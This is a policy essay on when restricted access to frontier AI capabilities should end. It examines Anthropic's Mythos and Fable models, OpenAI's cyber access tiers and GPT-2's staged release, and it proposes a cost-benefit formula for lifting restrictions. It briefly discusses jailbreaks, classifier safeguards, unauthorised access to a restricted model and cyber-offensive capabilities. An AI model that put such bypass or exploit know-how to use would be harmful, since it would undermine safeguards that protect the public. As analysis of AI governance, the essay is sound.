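# Sunset conditions for restricted access to frontier AI capabilities

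## What restricted access is and why it is meant to be temporary

Restricted access is any arrangement under which a developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to chosen or vetted users. On 7 April 2026, for example, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), only roughly 50 organisations got access at the start, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and they were to search their own systems for flaws. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but it set no date for the restriction to end.

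That warning supports only a temporary restriction. If others will soon have the same capability, withholding it helps only for a while, and somebody has to judge when it has stopped helping.

### Terms

Staged release means releasing to successively larger groups, with a decision before each step. A trusted access programme is a standing scheme in which users who prove their identity and purpose get abilities that the developer blocks for others.

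Both depend on where the model runs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates the model, meaning the trained network, from the system around it, which adds a user interface, safety filters and the rest of a working product. Safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a released model, usually combine training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring of use, and classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. When the developer runs the whole system on its own computers, it can make the classifier strict for ordinary accounts and lenient for verified ones while using the same model for both. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful behaviour.

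A developer has none of this control over an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) stress in *Position Paper* that a developer cannot retract such a model once copies have spread. One developer's open model may also make another's restrictions on a closed model pointless.

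Developers vet people because many abilities are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both protection and attack, or for both research and harm. A tester whom a bank hires to break into its network wants much the same help from a model as a thief does, and a classifier that reads only the request often cannot tell them apart. Proof of identity and purpose supplies the missing information, but vetted users still face limits. OpenAI designed its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to put fewer obstacles in the way of defenders while still preventing data theft, the creation of malware and unauthorised testing.

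### The scarcity argument

Anthropic's case for holding back Mythos Preview rests largely on what can be called the scarcity argument. It has three premises:

1. Few people have the capability yet.
2. Defenders who get it early can use the head start, for example to repair flaws before attackers find them.
3. The head start will end, because others will build or obtain the same capability.

In spring 2026 there was decent evidence for the first two. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's own comparison: the company's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That is a huge improvement over Anthropic's own earlier model, but scarcity depends on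 what everybody else has, and Willison added that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Defenders were using their head start, but they were finding flaws faster than they could fix them, and any flaw still unfixed when the head start ends will be as dangerous as before.

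The third premise is the one that makes the restriction temporary. Suppose it were false, and nobody else was ever going to catch up. Then there would be no head start to speak of, just a permanent ban, and a permanent ban needs a different defence. Suppose it is true. Then a time comes when attackers can get the capability elsewhere, and from then on the restriction mainly burdens the defenders who were never on the list. (Mainly, because the capability will not reach all attackers on the same day. A rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service may have it long before an ordinary criminal does.)

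So when a developer cites scarcity as the reason for restricting access but doesn't say when the restriction will end, it may have another reason. Or it may not have worked out how long a head start defenders need, or how anyone would notice that the head start was over.

Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview because it wanted better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of that class. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class widely once those safeguards were in place. Progress on safeguards is separate from progress by competitors, so safeguards could be ready while the capability was still rare, or could still be failing when every competitor had caught up.

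Developers may also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for the laboratories to control their most cyber-capable models while still making money from them. These observations do not refute the scarcity argument, because a restriction can help publicity or sales and also improve security. But they mean that a developer may have a motive to keep the restriction after the argument no longer applies.

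### Four things a developer can restrict

It also matters whether the developer is withholding a whole model or one ability within it. The developer of Mythos Preview withheld the whole model. OpenAI restricted one ability of its Voice Engine model. The public could use the model's ready-made voices in ChatGPT, but only selected partners could use it to copy a particular person's voice, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

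A developer can also restrict access to a finding made with a model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD because the maintainers had already patched it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. It promised to publish the details once a fix was in place.

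Finally, a restriction can apply to a class of users. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, qualifying security professionals get the same models as other customers, but with less blocking by classifiers.

Kembery and colleagues divide the subject differently, into the parts of a model that a developer shares, how people may use those parts, and which groups may do so. That scheme is better for comparing, say, a chat window with downloadable weights. However, it has no obvious place for findings, even though someone can do damage with a published flaw without ever having had access to the model used to find it.

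These restrictions can end at different times. The secrecy around a flaw should end when users have the patch, whether or not the model is still restricted. A developer can open a model to everyone and keep one of its abilities closed for years. If an exit condition doesn't specify which restriction will end, the developer can lift whichever one it least wants to keep and claim to have kept its word.

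### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Voice Engine

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment in restricted access. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later listed three tasks for that time, which were testing for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt, and no single event would show that all three were complete.

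OpenAI then staged the model's release more by size than by audience. It released four sizes to the public, smallest first, and gave only research partners early access to the larger ones.

| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | What OpenAI reported about others' ability to match it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many actors could already train a model of this size |
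| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; nobody had published a model of the full size |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Others had released larger models since August |

OpenAI had promised in February to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and in August it did. That promise is the nearest thing in this history to a sunset condition, meaning a fact or date, stated in advance, on which a restriction ends or must be justified again, but it covered only the discussion. The company listed factors it weighed before each release, such as the likelihood of replication and signs of misuse, but did not say what level of any factor would lead it to release a model or hold it back.

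The full model came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated actors could build such models without its help. In August it had estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, but in November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company admitted was too low to rely on alone. So the restriction ended because keeping it would have achieved little, even though one of the hoped-for defences, a reliable detector, was still missing.

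The restriction arguably ended late as well. By OpenAI's account, larger models had been appearing since August, and it kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That may have been worth a few weeks' wait, but it was a new reason for the restriction. Ossification is the survival of a restriction after its original reason has gone, and this was a mild, short-lived example.

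Two criticisms from the time have lasted. Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers were largely negative, and that some saw no motive for withholding the model except media attention. In OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described GPT-2 and released a small version, since motivated people could replicate the rest. Students at Brown University did, and published a similar model partly to show that it was feasible. Competitors learn from an announcement that a capability is achievable, which shortens the head start that the restriction is meant to protect.

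OpenAI changed its method with its next large model, GPT-3, keeping the model on its own computers and letting approved developers use it through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another. Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer allows controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system and tries to stop users from getting round the controls by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to disclose. Structured access lets a developer loosen or tighten the terms later, which nobody can do with a published file.

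OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021 for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards, including a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and reviews of applications before they went live, and did not cite competition as a reason. It still restricted what developers could do with the model. For example, it prohibited adult content because, it said, its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

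OpenAI restricted access to Voice Engine without setting an end date or committing to a wide release. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 29 March, previewed the model, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, especially in an election year. Scarcity can hardly have been the reason, since a number of startups already sold voice cloning, some of it to the public (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI wanted any broad release to include a check that the original speaker had knowingly taken part and a list of prominent people's voices that users could not copy. It also urged others to act, for example by phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts.

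More than a year later, BGR, a technology news site, found that only a short list of partners had access. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers, "to ensure safe use". According to OpenAI's current instructions for developers, an eligible customer must upload a recording in which the speaker reads out a set phrase of consent, and the voice must match the sample. This is very close to the check that OpenAI asked for in 2024. The restriction remains because OpenAI had described the check as something a broad release would need, and had never promised that a broad release would follow from it. Meanwhile, any API customer can create a new voice from a written description.

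### From staged release to standing programmes

A staged release of a downloadable model can be cut short if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The leading American laboratories have since moved towards trusted access programmes for their most capable cybersecurity models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three, and said that the organisations in Project Glasswing would move to one of these levels. A restriction on one model thus became a restriction on classes of users, and the programme will also cover new models as they appear.

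Deciding when to end restricted access is harder when a programme keeps adding new models. GPT-2's staged release was bound to end, if only because there were just four versions to release. A standing programme has no last step, and the company has to make the scarcity argument again for each new model. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues recommended that companies publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it or refusing release. A standing programme would have to apply those criteria to each model and capability separately, because a capability that was rare when the programme opened may be common by the time the next model joins.

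## How the 2026 restricted-access programmes work and what they say about ending

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model from the public. By December anyone could pay to use that model's successors, but with their riskier cybersecurity and biology abilities blocked. Only people and organisations Anthropic had vetted could use the less restricted versions. OpenAI had a similar arrangement by May. Both companies say they expect access to widen, but it is much less clear what, if anything, would lead them to stop vetting.

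### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, began on 7 April with twelve named members, including Anthropic, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The named members included Google, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic expected the work to continue for many months. The only deadline it set itself was to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

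On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

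Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such a model, so two hundred organisations were still a tiny share. Anthropic wrote that it would need highly robust safeguards before it could open the model to everyone, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built them.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". That was 63 days after the start of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day as an upgrade for Glasswing members. The two differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95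 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, so most customers were getting practically the full model. (An American export order then suspended access to both models for a time.)

In April, Anthropic tied any wide release of such models to better safeguards. This was in effect a sunset condition, and the company acted on it quickly. But an outsider could hardly have judged when the condition was met. A reader of the 2 June post would have guessed that the safeguards were months away.

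The two statements are compatible. On 2 June Anthropic said that the major challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released a week later were strong but imprecise, because it deliberately let them catch harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. That may well have been the right choice, since a security team whose harmless request is caught still gets an answer from the weaker model. But this was a lower standard than the one Anthropic had described on 2 June, and neither announcement set a threshold that outsiders could check.

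### Scans, verification programmes and newer versions

After June, Anthropic loosened access to the remaining abilities in several ways. On 21 August it began running Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, on Mythos 5. The customer gets a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot give the model instructions. A person must approve every patch. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans pay for the scans as ordinary usage. Anthropic also started working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

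Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less to work with. Providing only these outputs is a sensible way to share the benefit of a restricted model without sharing the model. But a detailed description of an unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker too, so the safety of this approach depends heavily on customers scanning only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

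In September Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models and moved the boundary between them. Anyone could now use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Requests for exploits still went to the company's Opus models, as did requests for penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic also changed its biology safeguards so that they fired 85 per cent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Research and development in the life sciences stayed restricted.

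Vetted users could get Mythos 5.1 through two trusted access programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional researchers safeguards suited to their work and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the launch. The older Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos models in September. At that point only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

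The expanded Cyber Verification Program of 6 October has three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
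| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their security work, and they must provide more for the higher tiers. For example, an in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access must show evidence of its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test beforehand. Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Glasswing members moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models.

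In six months Anthropic greatly widened access, from about 50 hand-picked organisations to a scheme in which an individual bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for a Mythos model and may get an answer in two days. The bug hunter would work under the lowest tier's safeguards, with less freedom than a Glasswing member has.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still offered Fable to everyone and Mythos by application, and cut the price to about a third of Mythos Preview's. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) extended access to Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for government work.

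### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model in spring 2026, was available to the public from the start, but OpenAI restricted what it would do for different users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which OpenAI published on 7 May 2026, set out three levels of access.

At the first level of access, everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. At the second, OpenAI gives vetted defenders the same model with fewer refusals, for jobs such as analysing malware, sorting reported flaws by urgency and checking that a patch works. At the third, OpenAI offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. It was meant for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, and it came with stronger checks on users and their accounts.

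OpenAI illustrated the differences with a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When asked to write a working exploit for it, the standard version refused and the version for vetted defenders complied. When asked to run the exploit against a live target, the vetted defenders' version offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber attacked a test server and took it over. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* noted that the Cyber model was less restricted than the standard one but no smarter. OpenAI said much the same, and recommended the vetted defenders' version as the starting point for most security teams.

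OpenAI wrote that "we expect access to broaden over time" as it gets better at verifying users, limiting them to approved purposes and monitoring for misuse. This is the closest the announcement comes to a sunset condition, but it falls well short of one. These improvements would help OpenAI vet more people with more confidence but would not give it a reason to stop vetting, and OpenAI did not say how much better it had to get at any of the three.

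With the release of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, OpenAI's top level of access began to offer greater ability as well as greater freedom. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), which summarises the company's own tests, the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to an earlier generation, the comparison doesn't show how much stronger GPT-6 Cyber is than the GPT-6 model it was built from. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cybersecurity capabilities Critical under its own safety framework, up from High for the previous Cyber model.

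The stated reason for restricting GPT-6 Cyber was the risk of misuse. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported concerns that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Access now runs through a trusted access programme called Daybreak, although the link for joining it in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* still leads to the Trusted Access for Cyber form. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a directory entry, describes Daybreak Red as OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity access and says organisations need further approval for this particular model. OpenAI is releasing the model in stages, starting with a select group of Daybreak Red customers and later including the rest. The announced plan does not extend access to the public.

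OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI first reviews factors such as their biosafety and security controls. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

### The end conditions side by side

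The table covers the main restrictions and what the companies have said about ending them.

| What is restricted | For whom it is open | Stated reason | Stated condition for ending | Who decides | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, the whole model | Glasswing members, about 200 organisations by June | A head start for defenders; risk of misuse | Better safeguards, for models of its class; no plan to release Preview itself | Anthropic, in talks with the US government | Fable 5 opened to the public after 63 days |
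| Cybersecurity abilities blocked in Fable | Glasswing members at first, now verified users in three tiers | The abilities are dual-use | None in the programme's rules | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Anyone has been able to search for flaws since September; exploit development still needs approval |
| Biology abilities blocked in Fable | Vetted life scientists | Possible help in making dangerous viruses or weapons | None specific; Anthropic hopes to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible" | Anthropic, with the US government | First participants enrolled by September |
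| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Risk of real-world harm | Access to broaden as verification and monitoring improve | OpenAI | OpenAI retires the preview on 1 February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Risk of more damaging attacks | Planned extension to all Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI | Launched on 5 November |

Anthropic opened its model to general use after about two months. Nearly six months later, the capabilities with the fewest safeguards are still limited to vetted users.

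A restriction can also end because the developer retires the model, as the entry for GPT-5.5-Cyber shows. Once OpenAI retires it, any promise to open it up by a later date would lapse without anyone new getting the capability. Much the same happened with Mythos Preview when its users moved to Mythos 5. New models now arrive every couple of months, so a condition that names only a model can become irrelevant before anyone has to honour it.

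### A stage or a permanent tier

Anthropic has sometimes described the remaining restriction as temporary. *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, an undated Anthropic page from the period of Mythos 5, said the company was rolling out access carefully "as we work toward general access". The list of announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also mentions a goal of opening Mythos 5 more broadly. The September release makes these statements somewhat more credible, because Anthropic lifted the restriction on one important ability, finding flaws, and made it available to everyone.

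Anthropic's more recent statements fit a permanent tier better. In August the company still explained Project Glasswing as a head start, but in the past tense, saying the programme "gave defenders a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models spread. In October it gave a different reason: "Cybersecurity is inherently dual use" (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Unlike a head start, this reason doesn't expire, so a restriction that rests on it alone has no natural end.

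The programme's design also suggests that Anthropic expects to keep it. It adds new models automatically and has seat limits, rules for companies that want to resell the service, and a deadline of 15 December 2026 for users in the lowest tier to adopt stronger login security. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a user's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The rules include nothing about when users will no longer need approval.

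The most likely reading is that the restricted tier is permanent, but that individual abilities will leave it as safeguards improve and new ones will enter with each model. Open-ended restriction is probably right for some abilities. Hardly anyone wants the public to have help attacking power grids, even if many competitors offer it. Such a restriction is much harder to defend for abilities like writing an exploit to prove to a sceptical software maker that a flaw is real, since ordinary security researchers do this all the time.

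The phrase "general access" doesn't specify which abilities Anthropic means. The company could fairly say that it has already kept its word, since everyone can use Fable, but a penetration tester still waiting for approval could just as fairly disagree.

### The "kingmaker" objection

Who passes vetting matters more if vetting is permanent. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the kingmakers of cybersecurity, because they now help to decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security vendors were rushing to get the new models into their products. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the launch partners of both Project Glasswing and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and smaller competitors had to sell against them without the same tools.

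In May, lawmakers and others argued that limits on sharing the flaws found through Project Glasswing could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage (Quartz, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened its rules so that members could share key information outside the programme.

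When a capability is scarce and dangerous, somebody has to choose who gets it first. Anthropic chose largely by how many people an attack on each organisation could harm, which is a reasonable way to decide whose software to repair first. This approach also favours large companies, some of which sell security products, and early access gives them a commercial advantage as well as the chance to fix their own code.

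Anthropic has since made it easier for smaller firms to join. A penetration-testing company with no well-known accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document its work. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, and the firm needs separate permission for each service or product in which it uses the model for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model, and for some defensive products whose customers cannot direct it. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

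Anthropic therefore has a say in what other security companies may sell, while selling its own security scanner. An advantage of a few weeks would do little harm to competition, but over several years customers would get used to the favoured vendors, and opening access to everyone might then not win customers back for the others. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will also consider the new application.

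## Stating the reason for a restriction so that it can expire

A restriction can expire only if the reason for it can become false. In October, Anthropic gave as the reason for its verification programme that cybersecurity is inherently dual-use, which cannot become false.

"The model is dangerous" is also a reason that cannot expire, because a model that can write exploits today will still be able to write them when many free tools can do the same. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and test results. It wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. The increase was relative to Claude Opus 4.6, so it will remain large however capable other models become.

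A reason can expire if it has the form "no unrestricted model can do X at cost Y". An invented example is "No model that people can use without vetting can turn a newly published browser flaw into a working attack for under $500." Somebody can test that every month, and one day it will be false. Because it names a task, the developer can't later justify the restriction by pointing to something else the model does well. The words "without vetting" mean that a rival's model doesn't count if it is just as hard to get. The cost matters because few attackers can pay $100,000 for an exploit, but a great many can pay $500.

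Developers can write reasons about safeguards or repairs in the same way if they specify the standard to be met. The reason Anthropic gave in April, that its safeguards were not ready, expired in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), but the company had never said what would count as ready.

### A simple model

Even a testable reason rarely becomes false overnight. Free tools get a little better, defenders fix some flaws, safeguards stop some attacks, and at some point the restriction is no longer worth its cost. A simple formula shows how these changes combine. It uses six quantities:

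- H is the monthly harm that open release would add if nobody else had the capability and nobody had repaired anything.
- r is the share of that harm that repairs remove.
- s is the share that attackers can already do with other tools.
- e is the share that safeguards on the released model stop.
- C is the monthly value that legitimate users lose under the restriction.
- g is the part of C that a release with safeguards would give back.

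H and C have to be in the same unit, and the other four run from 0 to 1. The developer should keep restricting while

H(1 − r)(1 − s)(1 − e) > gC

The left side is the harm that release would still add this month, and the right side is the value it would return.

If scarcity is the only factor, with no repairs and no safeguards, release would return everything legitimate users had lost, so g is 1. With H at 100 and C at 20 (all the numbers here are invented), the restriction is worth keeping until s reaches 0.8. If s rises evenly from 0 to 1, it reaches 0.8 after 4.8 months when the full rise takes six months, and after 9.6 months when it takes twelve. In both cases the restriction should end before attackers can do everything elsewhere, because the last fifth of the harm is no greater than what legitimate users are losing.

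Six months is a plausible figure. In April 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about that time.

Now suppose that repairs remove 30 per cent of the harm, safeguards stop half, and a release with those safeguards would restore 80 per cent of the lost value.

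| Invented case, with H = 100 and C = 20 | Harm release would add | Value it would return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs or safeguards, s = 0.7 | 30 | 20 | Keep |
| No repairs or safeguards, s = 0.8 | 20 | 20 | End |
| r = 0.3, e = 0.5, g = 0.8, s = 0.5 | 17.5 | 16 | Keep |
| r = 0.3, e = 0.5, g = 0.8, s = 0.6 | 14 | 16 | End |

In the last row, none of the three changes would have been enough alone. Release would add 40 units of harm with only the outside tools, 50 with only the safeguards, and 70 with only the repairs. So an exit clause that requires one change to be enough by itself will often keep a restriction in place too long.

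Stricter safeguards don't always bring release closer, either. A stricter classifier might stop 80 per cent of the harm instead of half, but block so many harmless requests that g falls from 0.8 to 0.3. When s is 0.55, release with the strict classifier would add 6.3 units of harm and return 6 units of benefit, so the restriction stays. Release with the looser one would add 15.75 and return 16, just enough to end the restriction. These values of g are also averages, which can hide large differences between users. For most Fable 5 customers, whose sessions rarely triggered the classifiers, g was probably high, but it was close to zero for a penetration tester whose main task they blocked.

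Each remaining restriction also needs its own calculation. Suppose the developer releases the safeguarded version to the public at s = 0.6, as in the last row, and lets only vetted users work without the safeguards. Removing the safeguards for everyone would add the 14 units of harm they now prevent and return only the 4 units of value still missing, so it isn't worth doing until s reaches about 0.89. With these numbers, it can be right to have both a public version and a vetted tier for a while, which is roughly what Anthropic does now.

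### Where the model fails

The formula multiplies the shares as if they were independent, but they aren't. If repairs remove half of an original harm of 100, and attackers can do half of the original harm with other tools, multiplying leaves 25. But release would add 50 if defenders have fixed exactly the flaws that other tools can exploit, and nothing if they have instead fixed all the others. With C at 20 and no safeguards, the developer should keep the restriction if release would add 25 or 50 and end it if release would add nothing, even though r and s are the same in all three cases. The shares for safeguards and outside tools probably aren't independent either, since a person skilled enough to get past a classifier is more likely to have other ways of attacking.

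A developer can barely measure H. It would have to estimate how many attacks its model would cause in a hypothetical world, and it sees only some of the attackers. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that developers design their access programmes without seeing all the threats, while the US government has classified intelligence.

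How much this matters depends on s. In the six-month example, raising H tenfold to 1,000 moves the end only from 4.8 months to 5.9, because once attackers can do everything elsewhere the restriction prevents nothing. If s instead stalls at 0.9, the restriction still ends when H is 100 but never ends when H is 1,000. A good estimate of s is therefore more useful than a good estimate of H for a capability that is spreading fast. For one that might stay rare, whether the restriction ever ends depends on H, which nobody can measure.

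The losses a restriction causes also change. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while price, infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps equivalent models from its defenders. Such defenders lose more by going without these models when the attackers are better armed. If these losses, C, rise from 20 to 40 as s goes from 0 to 1, the restriction in the six-month example should end after 4 months instead of 4.8.

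People also get around restrictions. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reported that at least one group had got into Mythos Preview without authorisation through one of Anthropic's vendors. The left side of the formula therefore overstates what a restriction prevents.

The most awkward problem is that restricting access slows repair. If few defenders have the model, they fix few flaws, so r stays low and the restriction still looks necessary, partly because of its own effects. A developer that cites unfixed software as its reason for restricting access should have to show that wider access wouldn't have led to more fixes.

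The formula is more useful for identifying the specific points on which people disagree about restriction than for computing an exit date, and nobody should use it to calculate one to the nearest week.

### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner defends short restrictions and rejects indefinite ones. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year, but reaching any fixed level gets much cheaper once somebody has done it. Within a couple of years, a task that took a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. In the formula, s therefore approaches 1 whatever the first developer does. Governments could try to keep s low, but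 they would have to police ever smaller computers and more people, with less and less success.

What remains is an interval that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It runs from the time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do until the time when attackers can do it. Delaying wide availability lengthens it at one end, and forecasting a capability earlier lengthens it at the other. During the buffer, governments and companies could prepare infrastructure operators for the coming attacks, build new defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery. (She says she is an expert in neither cybersecurity nor biosecurity, and offers these as examples only.)

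Her argument also implies a benefit that the monthly formula omits. Once s reaches 1, release adds no harm, but attackers still do harm with their other tools. In the invented example, that harm is 100 a month if defenders have repaired nothing and 70 if r is 0.3. The reduction of 30 a month continues long after the restriction ends, so it may be worth restricting somewhat beyond the date the formula gives, provided the extra time produces repairs that release would not have produced.

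That is a big proviso, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) is mostly about it. Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain as large an advantage over attackers as possible. This requires both keeping attackers out and getting defenders to use what they have been offered. For example, a hospital with an old computer system and nobody to supervise a new tool gets little from an account with Anthropic.

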